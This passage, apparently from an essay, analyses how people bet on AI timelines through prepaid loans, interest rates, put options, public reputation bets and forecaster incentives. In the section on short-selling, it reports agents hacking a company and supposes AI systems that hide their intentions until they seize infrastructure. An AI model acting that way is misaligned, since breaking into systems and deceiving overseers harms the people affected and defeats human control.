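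The more certain a bettor is that the world will end, the less reason he has to keep money for repayment. One commenter thought it might be rational for him to spend everything and deal with the damage to his reputation in the unlikely event that he survived. Colbourn rejected this, saying that people "burning the commons for short term gain" had caused the danger. Grilo doubted that Colbourn would become desperate enough to break his word, because he expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2024.

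Collateral would protect the lender, but it can take away what the borrower gains. Suppose Colbourn had put €20,000 in a locked account in return for Grilo's €10,000. He would have had €10,000 less to use in the years before 2028, when he needed the money most, and would have done better to donate €10,000 of his own. Yudkowsky made this objection too. Pledging something the borrower doesn't intend to sell, such as a house, avoids the problem. Colbourn considered this, but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. An escrow account needs a trustworthy holder, and an automated contract in cryptocurrency would have required far more collateral than the debt, in case prices crashed. Colbourn preferred to pledge his public reputation, but admitted that he couldn't expect people to take his word for it.

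Yudkowsky had already described a prepaid bet in instalments in 2007, for two people who expect the apocalypse in different years. The one who expects it in 2030 pays the other a fixed sum every year until 2020. If the world still exists then, the recipient pays back double that sum every year until 2030. This version is closer to a bet on timelines, because both sides expect the apocalypse but disagree about when.

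### Settling up every two years

In *Tamay's Shortform* (2022), Tamay Besiroglu proposes settling a long bet early, according to how the two bettors' opinions have changed. He describes the method using five-year periods. He and Barnett then offered two-year contracts, renewed until the final date, as an option for people who wanted to bet against them on AI milestones.

Suppose Ben, the believer, and Carl, the sceptic, disagree about whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2035. At a price of $500, Ben buys a contract from Carl that will pay $1,000 if it does. Two years later, each privately gives his current probability to an intermediary, who announces both at once. If Ben reports 90% and Carl 60%, the average is 75%, so the contract is worth $750. They can then end the bet, with Carl paying Ben the $250 difference, and Ben gets his money while he can still use it.

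Carl could save money by lying. If he reported 20%, the average would drop to 55% and he would owe only $50. Besiroglu therefore requires each bettor to accept a further bet at the probability he has just reported, with the other bettor choosing the side. Ben could then buy more contracts from Carl at $200 each, although Carl thinks they are worth $600. Each percentage point Carl takes off his report saves him $5 on the original contract but loses him $10 on a further contract of the same size. He therefore expects to lose money by lying if the further bet is more than half as large as the first. Besiroglu says only that the further bet should be a substantial fraction of the first.

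One critic pointed out that one side can owe the other money even if neither changes his mind. If Ben believed 90% and Carl 40% from the beginning, a starting price of $500 favoured Ben. Two years later the average of their unchanged beliefs is still 65%, so Ben collects $150. Besiroglu answered that in any bet the side with the more favourable odds expects to gain more. That is true, but an ordinary bet pays out only after the outcome is known. Setting the starting price at the average of their opening beliefs, $650 here, would remove most of the problem if both men stated those beliefs honestly.

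Another critic saw no reason to expect the bettors to get closer to the truth about something they still couldn't test, and advised them to find nearer events on which their predictions differ. The objection matters most to the short-timelines side. Ben can't profit from AI progress that Carl dismisses, and if AGI arrives suddenly within the first two years, Ben won't have been paid anything. Besiroglu's contract helps a believer in short timelines who expects to convince the other bettor some time before the end.

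### Interest rates as a bet by everyone

Prepaid bets also suggest that real interest rates would rise if belief in short timelines became common. A 40% chance of extinction within 3.7 years amounts to about 13% a year. If everybody believed that, hardly anyone would save at 5%. People would spend or try to borrow, and real rates would have to reach about 21%, the rate in Caplan's 2026 bet, before anyone would lend.

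The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that a happy ending would affect interest rates in the same way. A woman who expects AI to make her ten times richer by 2035 has little reason to go without things today so as to have another $1,000 then. She also wants to spend more and save less. A simplified version of the usual model gives

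real interest rate ≈ ρ + δ + γ × g

Here ρ measures people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of an event that makes savings irrelevant, g is the expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and δ at zero, the rate is 3%. Adding a 5% yearly risk of extinction raises it to 8%. Growth of 15% without that risk gives a rate of 16%.

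In January 2023, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating its likelihood. A trader who believes markets are underestimating it can bet against long-term bonds. If the real yield on a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years rises from 2% to 4%, its price falls by 44%, so the trader can profit decades before the payment is due.

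But the trader profits only if other people change their minds while money still matters. A contract that pays $100 on the day after AI makes money irrelevant would be worthless to whoever owns it then, so nobody should want to buy it the day before, or the day before that, unless he hopes to resell it to someone who hasn't realized this. A trade on interest rates avoids this problem only if rates rise early, which would require many people to save less. The world's assets come to at least $500 trillion. Spending a $1 billion fortune would use up at most 0.0002% of them, and it might take tens of millions of savers to move the rate noticeably.

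On this view, the interest rate reflects the expectations of well-off savers more than the judgement of the best-informed investors. Low rates are still good evidence that most savers don't expect extinction or enormous wealth soon, but weaker evidence that they are right. Investors who expect AI soon can also find more attractive trades than bonds, such as buying shares in AI companies or taking out a low-interest 30-year mortgage, which is Kokotajlo's loan on a larger scale.

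The link between growth and saving may be looser than the formula implies. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI's main benefit were something nobody can buy today, such as a cure for ageing, people might save for it. They might also save because they expect to lose their jobs. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete to be rich when transformative AI arrives, because the richest will control most of the automated labour. In this model, one-year interest rates still rise, to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

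### What bond yields did when new models came out

Interest rates depend on much besides AI, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, looked at how yields changed around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors expect transformative AI sooner, yields on US government bonds should have risen. Instead they fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and were still down 15 trading days after the release. Yields on inflation-protected and corporate bonds moved similarly.

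In the paper's model, the average release lowered the yearly probability of "doom" or "bliss" by 0.132 percentage points, or lowered expected growth, or did some of each. Doom and bliss affect bond prices identically because savings are useless in both, so we can't tell from bond prices which one investors have in mind. Greater uncertainty about growth can also lower yields by giving people a reason to save, but Andrews and Farboodi find that it doesn't explain the fall.

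The totals are hard to believe. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) calculates that together the releases would have cut long-term yields, which averaged only about 4.25%, by 1.5 percentage points, and the yearly probability of doom or bliss by three points. That probability would have had to start at 3% or more. Investors would have had to seriously expect one or the other at the start of 2023 and then think it less likely as the models improved, while forecasters were moving their dates for AGI closer.

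Björkegren repeated the exercise with 47 models released from late 2022 to 2025. The earlier sample was almost entirely proprietary, and he added many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.10 points around the typical proprietary release but rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. With both kinds together, the effect was roughly zero. If bond traders were reacting to timelines, yields should have moved differently around releases after which Metaculus forecasters brought their AGI date forward than around those after which they pushed it back, but he found no meaningful difference. The rise around open releases is less certain than the fall around proprietary ones, and both studies assume that release dates don't coincide with other news that moves bonds. For now, neither gives much reason to think investors' timelines have shortened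 or lengthened.

### Why worried people don't short the market

In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Tyler Cowen asks why people who really expect an AI catastrophe don't bet on falling share prices. The journalist Tom Chivers had given him the usual answer. Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make betting against shares a terrible idea, and sees some risk that it kills everyone, which would make the bet pointless.

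Cowen suggests keeping the shares and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on "out-of-the-money" puts. A put gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price until a certain date. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays only in a crash. Cowen thinks that many, perhaps almost all, of the bad scenarios include a period of alarm in which the owner could cash in before anyone dies. Strange Loop Canon, a blog, lists two common answers to his question. One is that worried people already own AI shares ("We bought Nvidia. We got rich."). Cowen dismisses this because shares give a normal return even to somebody whose reasons for buying them are completely wrong. The other is that markets can't price an event nobody has seen before. Cowen thinks that if the market underprices the danger, there is even more reason to buy puts.

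Whether he is right depends on how much warning people would get. Suppose a put costs $5,000 and pays $100,000 if the market crashes within a year, so the buyer needs a 5% chance of a crash to break even. A believer who expects AI to lift profits might estimate a 3% chance of an ordinary crash and a further 10% chance that AI takes over that year. The put is worth buying only if at least one in five of those takeovers would first cause a crash and leave him time to spend the winnings. Someone who expects AI systems to hide their intentions until they control the infrastructure might think only one in fifty would. He should decline the put even if he is very worried about a takeover.

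In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen finds it absurd to see the danger coming years ahead but assume that nobody else will notice as the evidence mounts. He adds that a believer who pays for the puts out of savings loses nothing if the end comes suddenly, because he would never have spent the money. That is true of a saver, but not of Colbourn, who wanted to give the money to PauseAI. Events in 2026 lend Cowen's first point some support. On a podcast with Shapira (2026), who had set out his own investment views that July in *I Raised an AI Investor's P(Doom) Live On Air*, the journalist Robert Wright said that politicians' new interest in AI risk was mostly due to the swarm of OpenAI agents that had hacked the company Hugging Face. A public scare can evidently come well before any takeover, though this doesn't show whether it would crash the stock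 market.

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and puts the chance of doom at 50%, keeps his money in the market. He expects an "Icarus curve", in which AI is the best thing that ever happened to the economy until it stops listening to humans. He also argues that shares are still worth about 20 times expected earnings after accounting for his pessimism, the same as the S&P 500's price. The arithmetic can work. If companies pay out all their earnings, a fair price is next year's earnings divided by a rate equal to the return investors require plus the yearly risk of doom minus growth. A 50% chance of doom by 2050 is about 3% a year. With a required return of 8% and growth of 6%, the rate is 8 + 3 − 6, or 5%, which gives a price of 20 times earnings. Growth of 3% with no risk of doom gives the same price.

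Faster growth can offset the effect of extinction risk on share prices, but both push interest rates up. Shapira called the interest-rate part of his reply "Where Cowen Has Me". Someone who expects both a boom and a catastrophe can own shares at 20 times earnings without contradicting himself, but he should find low long-term interest rates very surprising and be eager to borrow at them.

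## Reputation as the stake

A forecaster who expects to have no use for money in 2035 still wants people to listen to him now, so he may prefer to stake his reputation. The blog Strange Loop Canon recommends that worried people who can't find a suitable trade make a specific public prediction about AI, which raises their standing if it comes true. It compares this to buying a cheap call option, a contract that pays a lot if an asset's price rises enough.

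A forecaster's reputation is at stake only if the forecaster makes a dated claim, an audience remembers it, somebody judges whether it came true, and people then change whom they believe, invite or fund. Greg Colbourn was relying on all four conditions when he offered his reputation as security for his €20,000 debt.

Many claims about AI can't be shown to be wrong. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that he was "basically 70 to 80% there", a claim with no date. He also expected AGI "within the next couple years", able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer but still "jagged", or much better at some tasks than others. "Almost" and "jagged" would let him explain away any task that AI still fails. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived, but by AGI he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly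 popular billion-dollar app.

Forecasters can still avoid being held to a dated prediction if they keep replacing it with a new one. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. In 2025 he said that superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* lists both predictions and grades the first "mostly false", but someone who hears only Musk's latest date won't learn that he missed an earlier one. Public graders such as Taylor and AI Forecast Ledger help only the people who look them up.

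A prediction can be hard to judge even when everyone remembers the wording. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. Taylor marks this false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure, but someone who counts lines could reach a different verdict. Even a clear verdict may not change what people think of the forecaster. Piers Corbyn's record against the bookmaker didn't impress the weather service, and an investor who thinks AI will be enormously profitable may not mind that a chief executive was two years early.

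### Marcus against Brundage

The written terms of the best-known reputation bet on AI timelines address the first three of these problems. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage listed ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October after six years, bet that it would.

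| What AI must be able to do | Whose ability it should match |
|---|---|
| Watch a new film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | An ordinary adult |
| Read a new novel and answer questions about plot, character and motive that go beyond the literal text | An ordinary adult |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of *New York Times* length and quality, without obvious inventions | An ordinary adult |
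| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | An ordinary adult |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | An expert |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who isn't an expert | An expert |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | The very best |
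| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement | The very best |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | The very best |
| Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check | The very best |

If AI can do eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At face value, Brundage breaks even if AI's chance of success is 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. The two men attribute the odds to Brundage's strong confidence and rightly warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them, since Marcus should accept these terms whether he gives AI a 5% or an 85% chance.

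But each has also pledged to donate his own sum whoever wins, so the result doesn't change how much either of them pays. The winner only chooses where all $22,000 goes. Suppose Brundage thinks a dollar does 80% as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own. Losing then costs him the equivalent of $4,000, and winning gains him $400. He still breaks even with a 91% chance of winning, but the penalty for exaggerating his confidence is a fifth of the apparent one. If he privately gave himself a 60% chance, he would expect to lose the equivalent of $1,360 instead of $6,800.

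Marcus has more of his reputation at stake than Brundage. He drew the tasks from essays he had published in 2023 and 2024, so he can hardly complain that they measured the wrong thing. The bettors left out his physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Brundage has a better excuse if he loses, since one reader commented that the tasks involving books, screenplays and discoveries went well beyond AGI and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. If AI manages only seven tasks, Brundage will lose the bet, but many readers may still decide that he understood AI better than Marcus did.

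Judges whom both men accept will decide the bet, and they can consult anyone and take months over it. They must decide whether each task was feasible by the deadline with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if they haven't seen a system perform it. This protects Brundage if nobody builds a system to write obituaries, for example, but the judges would then be ruling on a system that doesn't exist. The tasks can't be split among ten separate systems, although the terms allow some tailoring to each task.

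The mathematics task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs, until the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had first framed the challenge. The new version uses easier proofs, which must either rest on existing libraries of computer-checkable mathematics or be traceable to them by reading a limited number of extra pages. The bettors have not yet announced the limit. To pass, a system must convert all 20 of 20 papers drawn from different areas. A system that succeeds on 97% of papers would pass only 54% of the time.

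### How the tasks stood in late 2026

Marcus came out ahead in the first year. He predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and Taylor judged that he was right. She thought AI might pass the reading task, but not any four of the tasks.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations responsible for Lean and its main library certified the proof the next day. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI #196* reports that Anthropic had used Claude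 to cut it to 76,000 lines within a week. An AI that can do this is probably close to passing the conversion task, though the bet requires it to translate other people's published proofs.

It is much less clear whether the proof would count as a discovery made "with little or no human involvement". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls it "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that Alpöge guided the work extensively for months and that current AI could not have done it alone. If the judges agree, the proof fails the condition, and months of an expert's time may also exceed the ten person-weeks. Alpöge gives Claude more credit than Marcus does. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he pointed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances beyond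 his command of some of the mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has a similar problem. Its president said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", and it has not decided whether to pay.

The answer matters a great deal to Brundage because AI may fail both writing tasks. Mowshowitz wrote in the same November post that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing. If they still can't write at the level of a Pulitzer or an Oscar at the end of 2027, Brundage will have used both of the failures the bet allows him, and AI would have to pass all eight other tasks, including the discoveries. If the tasks were independent, AI would need about a 99% chance of passing each one to have a 91% chance of passing all eight.

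In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, which implies an expected loss for Brundage of about $16,300 at face value. They were optimistic about individual tasks over a longer period, giving a 90% chance that AI would be able to convert arbitrary proofs before 2030. But forecasters have been slow to anticipate AI's progress in mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that a week before the proof was announced, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Brundage's chances have probably improved since January 2025, but with thirteen months left, 91% is hard to defend unless AI learns to write well or the judges are lenient about what it has already written.

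### Buying an admission

Judges will decide the bet between Brundage and Marcus, but a forecaster who only wants his opponent to admit he was right has a harder task. Daniel Kokotajlo told LessWrong readers in 2020 that he needed help more than money, and followed up with three proposals in *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (2020).

Kokotajlo would pay a sceptic some money immediately. If the sceptic later moved a long way towards his view, the sceptic would say publicly that Kokotajlo had been right and give him a platform. Unlike in a prepaid bet, the cash goes to the sceptic, because the believer wants credibility while there is still time to use it. Kokotajlo himself saw that the sceptic decides whether he has changed his mind, and that once he has the money he has a reason to decide that he hasn't.

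Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with longer timelines, said he would take the offer but would like to think he'd make the admission anyway. Kokotajlo concluded that the deal suits people who would give credit if they had bet but not otherwise, "perhaps a narrow band". With an outside judge, the deal would suit more people. Besiroglu's rule of a further bet at the reported probability might also help, because a sceptic who pretended to be unmoved would have to bet at odds they thought were bad.

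Kokotajlo also offered to pay sceptics for two recorded hours of conversation about timelines, plus a coupon for two more, hoping they would come round sooner. Shah priced his time at $1,000 an hour for something with no impact, so at most $4,000 for the four hours, and Kokotajlo thought he might pay it. But Shah doubted that either of them would move much. In his experience, people who said a discussion had changed their minds rarely behaved differently afterwards, and when people did change over a year, it was more often because of something they had read. He would probably have talked for free once he was less busy, just to understand Kokotajlo's position. Another sceptic, Neel Nanda, was willing to do it for free straight away. The price someone asks is therefore weak evidence of their timelines. The conversations might also have changed Kokotajlo's mind, since he had formed his current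 views mostly in the previous six months and would earlier have put his median 20 to 25 years away. He also suggested a public debate, where he would hope to persuade the audience.

Kokotajlo's most ambitious idea was a prepaid bet in working time. For five years, the sceptic would give a percentage of his hours to projects that Kokotajlo chose, and Kokotajlo would then give the sceptic the same percentage of his own hours for the rest of his life. At 10%, the sceptic would give half a year of work and get three years back over the next thirty. Shah refused because he thought he'd probably have 10 to 100 times less impact on research he didn't believe in. On that estimate, Kokotajlo would get the equivalent of between two days and three weeks of Shah's normal work, and Shah was just as pessimistic about what Kokotajlo would achieve for him. Kokotajlo accepted the criticism. Unlike money,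 work loses most of its value when the person doing it thinks the project is a mistake.

### Long Bets

Long Bets is a public registry run by the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking. Since 2002, it has tried to give predictions a set date, a record and a judge. A predictor pays $50 to publish a claim, and a challenger can then make a bet against it that runs for at least two years. Each side puts up the same amount, at least $200, and the whole pot goes to the winner's chosen charity.

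In one of its earliest wagers, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with a total of $20,000 at stake. In a Turing test, judges hold typed conversations with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. Kapor and Kurzweil chose a demanding version, in which the machine has to fool at least two of three judges in two-hour interviews.

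The money can't explain why anyone would make a bet that long. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, worked this out in 2017 for a donor who could bet or could invest the same sum in shares and donate it later. Gwern guessed that the stakes would grow at 3% a year in the registry's cautious fund, half of whose growth goes to the foundation, against 7% in shares. With probability p of winning after t years, the bet does more for charity only if

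2p × 1.03^t > 1.07^t

A two-year bet beats investing the stake in shares only if p, the bettor's chance of winning, is above 54%. Over ten years p has to be above 73%, and beyond about 18 years the bet is worse even for somebody certain to win. Kapor and Kurzweil's bet runs for 27 years. On Gwern's assumptions, the $20,000 in the fund would grow to about $44,000 by 2029, while the winner's own $10,000 would have grown to about $62,000 in shares. The winner will therefore have given his charity less than he could have, in exchange for a public record that he was right.

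Few people seem to be reading that record. By February 2017 the registry had attracted 29 bets in 15 years, and Google searches for it averaged around 25 a day. The investor Warren Buffett's bet that an index fund would beat hedge funds got wide coverage, which Gwern credits to the million-dollar stake and to Buffett himself. The registry's even-odds rule also keeps people out. Two people who put the chance of an event at 40% and 60% can bet against each other, but two at 50% and 100% can't, and Brundage couldn't have offered his ten-to-one odds there. Predictors also don't have to deposit the $200, so they can publish a claim and ignore anyone who challenges it. Gwern offered to bet against four predictions, including one that self-replicating manufacturing machines would be commonplace by 2020, and reported interest from only one of the predictors.

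Gwern also checked the expired predictions and counted over three times as many false as true. Offering an even bet implies that the predictors thought their claims were at least as likely to be true as false. If they did, they were badly overconfident. Another explanation is that publishing a doubtful claim cost them $50 and nothing else.

### When a loud prediction pays

Suppose a correct prediction raises a forecaster's standing by G and a wrong one lowers it by L. He gains on average from making the prediction when

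p > L / (G + L)

The same break-even formula applies with reputation in place of dollars. If a correct prediction makes a forecaster famous and people mostly forget a wrong one, the gain G might be 10 and the loss L only 2. A confident public prediction then improves the forecaster's reputation on average if its probability of being right is above 2/12, or about 17%. Ana, the invented forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance by the end of 2028, would gain 1.6 on average by announcing that it is coming by then, even though she thinks it probably isn't.

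L can be small because few people remember a miss, even if those who do are unforgiving. A miss might hurt her reputation as much as a hit helps it, but if only one person in five remembers the miss, L is 2. If everyone remembered, L would be 10 and she would need a probability above 50% to expect a gain. At 30% she would expect to lose 4, so she would do better to keep quiet or publish the 30% estimate.

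Short memories also distort what the audience learns. If a hundred forecasters each make a confident public prediction that has a 20% chance of coming true, about twenty will be right. Listeners who have forgotten the other eighty will overestimate the skill of those twenty.

Sceptics have the opposite pattern. "No AGI next year" has been right every year so far, but each success adds very little to a sceptic's reputation because few people notice when nothing happens. If each success adds 1 point and the eventual miss takes away 20, he needs to be more than 95% sure each year for the forecast to be worth repeating. He loses much less if he can argue that what arrived wasn't really AGI, which is a good reason to make him list his ten tasks beforehand.

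### Herding, shading and exaggerating

Audiences compare forecasters with one another, which the formula leaves out. Economists have modelled how these comparisons affect forecasters' honesty.

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, explain why a manager choosing investments might copy a colleague against his own evidence. The argument also applies to forecasters. Some managers are good, meaning that they see informative evidence, while the rest see only noise, and neither the managers nor their audience know who is good. The crucial assumption is that good managers tend to see the same evidence and so make the same mistakes.

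Say the audience starts with a 50% belief that Ben is good. A good forecaster's evidence points the right way 80% of the time and a bad one's 50%, and any two good forecasters see identical evidence. AGI by 2030 is a toss-up beforehand. Ana says that it will arrive, but Ben's evidence points the other way. The two cancel out, so he is back at 50%. If the audience takes both forecasts at face value, this is how likely it will then think it that Ben is good:

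| What Ben says | If he turns out right | If he turns out wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| He contradicts Ana | 53% | 13% | 33% |
| He agrees with Ana | 65% | 46% | 56% |

Being wrong alone ruins Ben's reputation, whereas being wrong with Ana lowers it by four points, because two good forecasters could easily have made the same mistake. So he agrees with her. The audience in the model understands this, so it learns nothing about Ben from his forecast, and it never hears of his evidence. If good forecasters made their mistakes independently, both rows would average 45% in this example, and Ben would gain nothing by copying Ana.

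In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen model a forecaster who shades his forecast towards the consensus even without a colleague to copy. He has private evidence, and everybody knows the consensus. Once the outcome is known, the audience judges his ability by how close his evidence must have been to it. If the consensus for AGI is 2040, Ben's evidence points to 2030, and the two deserve equal weight, his honest forecast is 2035. But an audience that hears 2035 will work out that his evidence pointed to 2030. Ben expects AGI in 2035 and would look better if his evidence seemed to have pointed to that year, so he announces 2037 or 2038.

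This can't last, because the audience learns to correct for it and Ben then has to shade further. In the model's equilibrium, exact dates lose credibility and forecasters can convey only rough claims such as "sooner than most people think". The audience learns less than Ben knows, though it isn't systematically misled.

Contests have the opposite effect. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's version, the forecaster closest to the truth wins the whole prize, or splits it with anyone who gave the same forecast. Suppose Ben and nine others would all name 2030, which each thinks has a 20% chance. Naming 2030 would earn Ben 2% of the prize on average. If he thinks 2027 has a 5% chance and nobody else has named it, he would do better to name 2027.

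Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, find something similar for probabilities. Their forecasters receive a score that rewards honesty, but they also care about beating each other, so they typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. Suppose Ben believes that AGI by the end of 2028 is 60% likely, and a rival's number is as likely to be above 60% as below it. The higher number wins if AGI arrives and the lower one if it doesn't. An honest 60% beats the rival half the time, while 99% beats him whenever AGI arrives, which Ben thinks is 60% of the time. But exaggerating worsens Ben's score. If the penalty is the squared distance from the outcome, it rises from 0.24 to 0.39 on average. A forecaster who cares enough about winning will accept the worse score, and he will look overconfident even though his private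 beliefs are sensible. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a reader who knows how much forecasters exaggerate can correct for it.

### Which of these fits AI forecasters

Whether reputation encourages bold forecasts or herding depends on who is watching. A public argument on social media resembles a contest, because attention goes to whoever predicted the outcome, and "about 30% by 2028" is hard to turn into a headline. A civil servant or cautious academic who would suffer for being wrong alone is closer to Scharfstein and Stein's manager. AI researchers also read the same papers and watch the same models come out, so even the good ones are likely to be wrong together, which is the condition for herding in their model.

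The consensus that matters for a forecaster's reputation may be the one among his colleagues. An engineer whose colleagues all say 2028 can say 2028 without risk at work. Outsiders think he is being daring or exaggerating, but he could be conforming to the view inside his laboratory.

Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 that she graded had overestimated progress. That fits a contest for attention, but she gives a simpler explanation, that people who expect dramatic progress soon are more likely to make notable predictions about it. A better test would compare the dates the same people give anonymously and in public. Public dates further from the consensus than the anonymous ones would indicate competition for attention, while public dates closer to it would indicate herding or shading.

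None of the models covers a forecaster who profits as soon as people believe him. Call that benefit B. He receives it whether or not the prediction comes true, so he should make the prediction when

p > (L − B) / (G + L)

With G at 10 and L at 2, a benefit of 1 halves the threshold to about 8%. If the benefit is 2 or more, he gains on average by making the prediction, however unlikely he thinks it is. For the head of an AI company that needs investors, B could easily be larger than any harm a critic can do to him in three years' time. R&D World quotes Marcus as saying that society is placing "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close. Brockman may be sincere about the next couple of years, but he would have a reason to make the prediction even if he weren't. Marcus also has a financial motive, because he sells books, but the sums are smaller.

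Laboratory staff can also help their predictions come true. A company that has publicly promised a result by a certain date can move people and computers to it, which raises p and makes the promise more informative, though the company may neglect less visible work to do so. In the Marcus–Brundage bet, a laboratory could spend heavily on the film task in the autumn of 2027. This would matter less than usual because the judges can credit a feasible task that nobody has attempted.

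People who warn of danger can lose standing because their warnings work. If a forecaster says that AI will cause a disaster by 2030, and this frightens governments into preventing it, his prediction will be wrong even though it was useful. He may well accept the loss of standing for that result. But an audience that counts only hits and misses can't distinguish him from someone who was never right about the danger, unless he also said what he expected to happen if nobody acted.

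A claim made by someone with a financial interest can still be credible if outsiders can check it quickly. The Riemann announcement came in the same week as Anthropic's stock market flotation, and Mint reports that, because of the flotation, Alpöge first asked Amodei whether he could announce it. Anthropic stood to gain a great deal if people believed him. But the claim was about something he had already done, and outsiders with no shares in the company needed only a day to check it. A forecast of AGI in 2028 can attract investors just as quickly, but nobody can check it until then.

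## What accepted and refused odds say about beliefs

The odds a bettor offers show only a limit on the probability he assigns to an event. In 2025 Remmelt, who goes by his first name on the Effective Altruism Forum and wants AI companies restricted, offered to bet that the AI market would crash within a year. He would receive $25,000 if it did and pay $3,125 if it didn't. He described the odds as 1 to 7 and said they implied a 12.5% chance of a crash. The odds were actually 1 to 8, so he would break even on average if the chance of a crash was about 11%.

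When a reader asked why he offered such poor odds, he replied, "Frankly, because I'd want to profit from it." He guessed a 40% chance of a crash that year, though he hadn't yet defined a crash and expected to lower the figure once he did. At 40%, his expected gain was about $8,100. The offer alone therefore showed that he thought a crash more likely than 11%, but not how much more.

Another forum user, named Marcus (not the AI critic Gary Marcus), took him up on it at different odds. Remmelt now risks $5,000 to win $25,000, and he wins if at least two of these three conditions are met:

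- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter from the third of 2025 to the fourth of 2026.

Remmelt's break-even probability is 5,000 / 30,000, or 16.7%. He put the chance of a crash under these terms at about a quarter, which gave him an expected gain of $2,500. His opponent put it at about 4% and expected to gain $3,800. From the odds alone, an onlooker could have inferred only that Remmelt's estimate was above 16.7% and his opponent's was below it.

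The limit also applies only to the day the two men agreed to the bet. Remmelt later lowered his estimate to one in eight, which gives his side an expected loss of $1,250. He can't sell his position as a trader could, so the bet stands as though he still held his original belief.

The criteria now look hopeless for him. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) reports annualised revenue, which can overstate what a growing company earned over the year. But a single month at that rate brings in about $1.67 billion, more than the threshold for the whole year. Nvidia took $89 billion from data centres in the quarter to 26 July 2026, over ten times the threshold (Fortune, *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, 2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of that July (Reuters, *Anthropic revenue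 run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026).

### When a dollar is worth more on one side of the bet

Remmelt planned to give his winnings to organisers who could act quickly to restrict AI companies while they were weak from a crash. Money may do more good for that purpose after a crash than without one. The bet was partly a hedge, a position that pays out when its owner most needs the money.

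The break-even formula assumes that a dollar is worth the same in both cases. To drop that assumption, write v1 for the value of a dollar to the bettor if the event happens and v0 for its value if it doesn't. With probability p he gains G dollars worth v1 each, and otherwise he loses L dollars worth v0 each. He should accept if

p × v1 × G ≥ (1 − p) × v0 × L

which gives a new break-even probability:

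p = v0 × L / (v0 × L + v1 × G)

If a dollar is worth twice as much to Remmelt after a crash, he breaks even at a 9% chance of a crash rather than 16.7%. At his later estimate of one in eight, he would still be content with the bet if a dollar were worth at least 1.4 times as much to him after a crash as without one.

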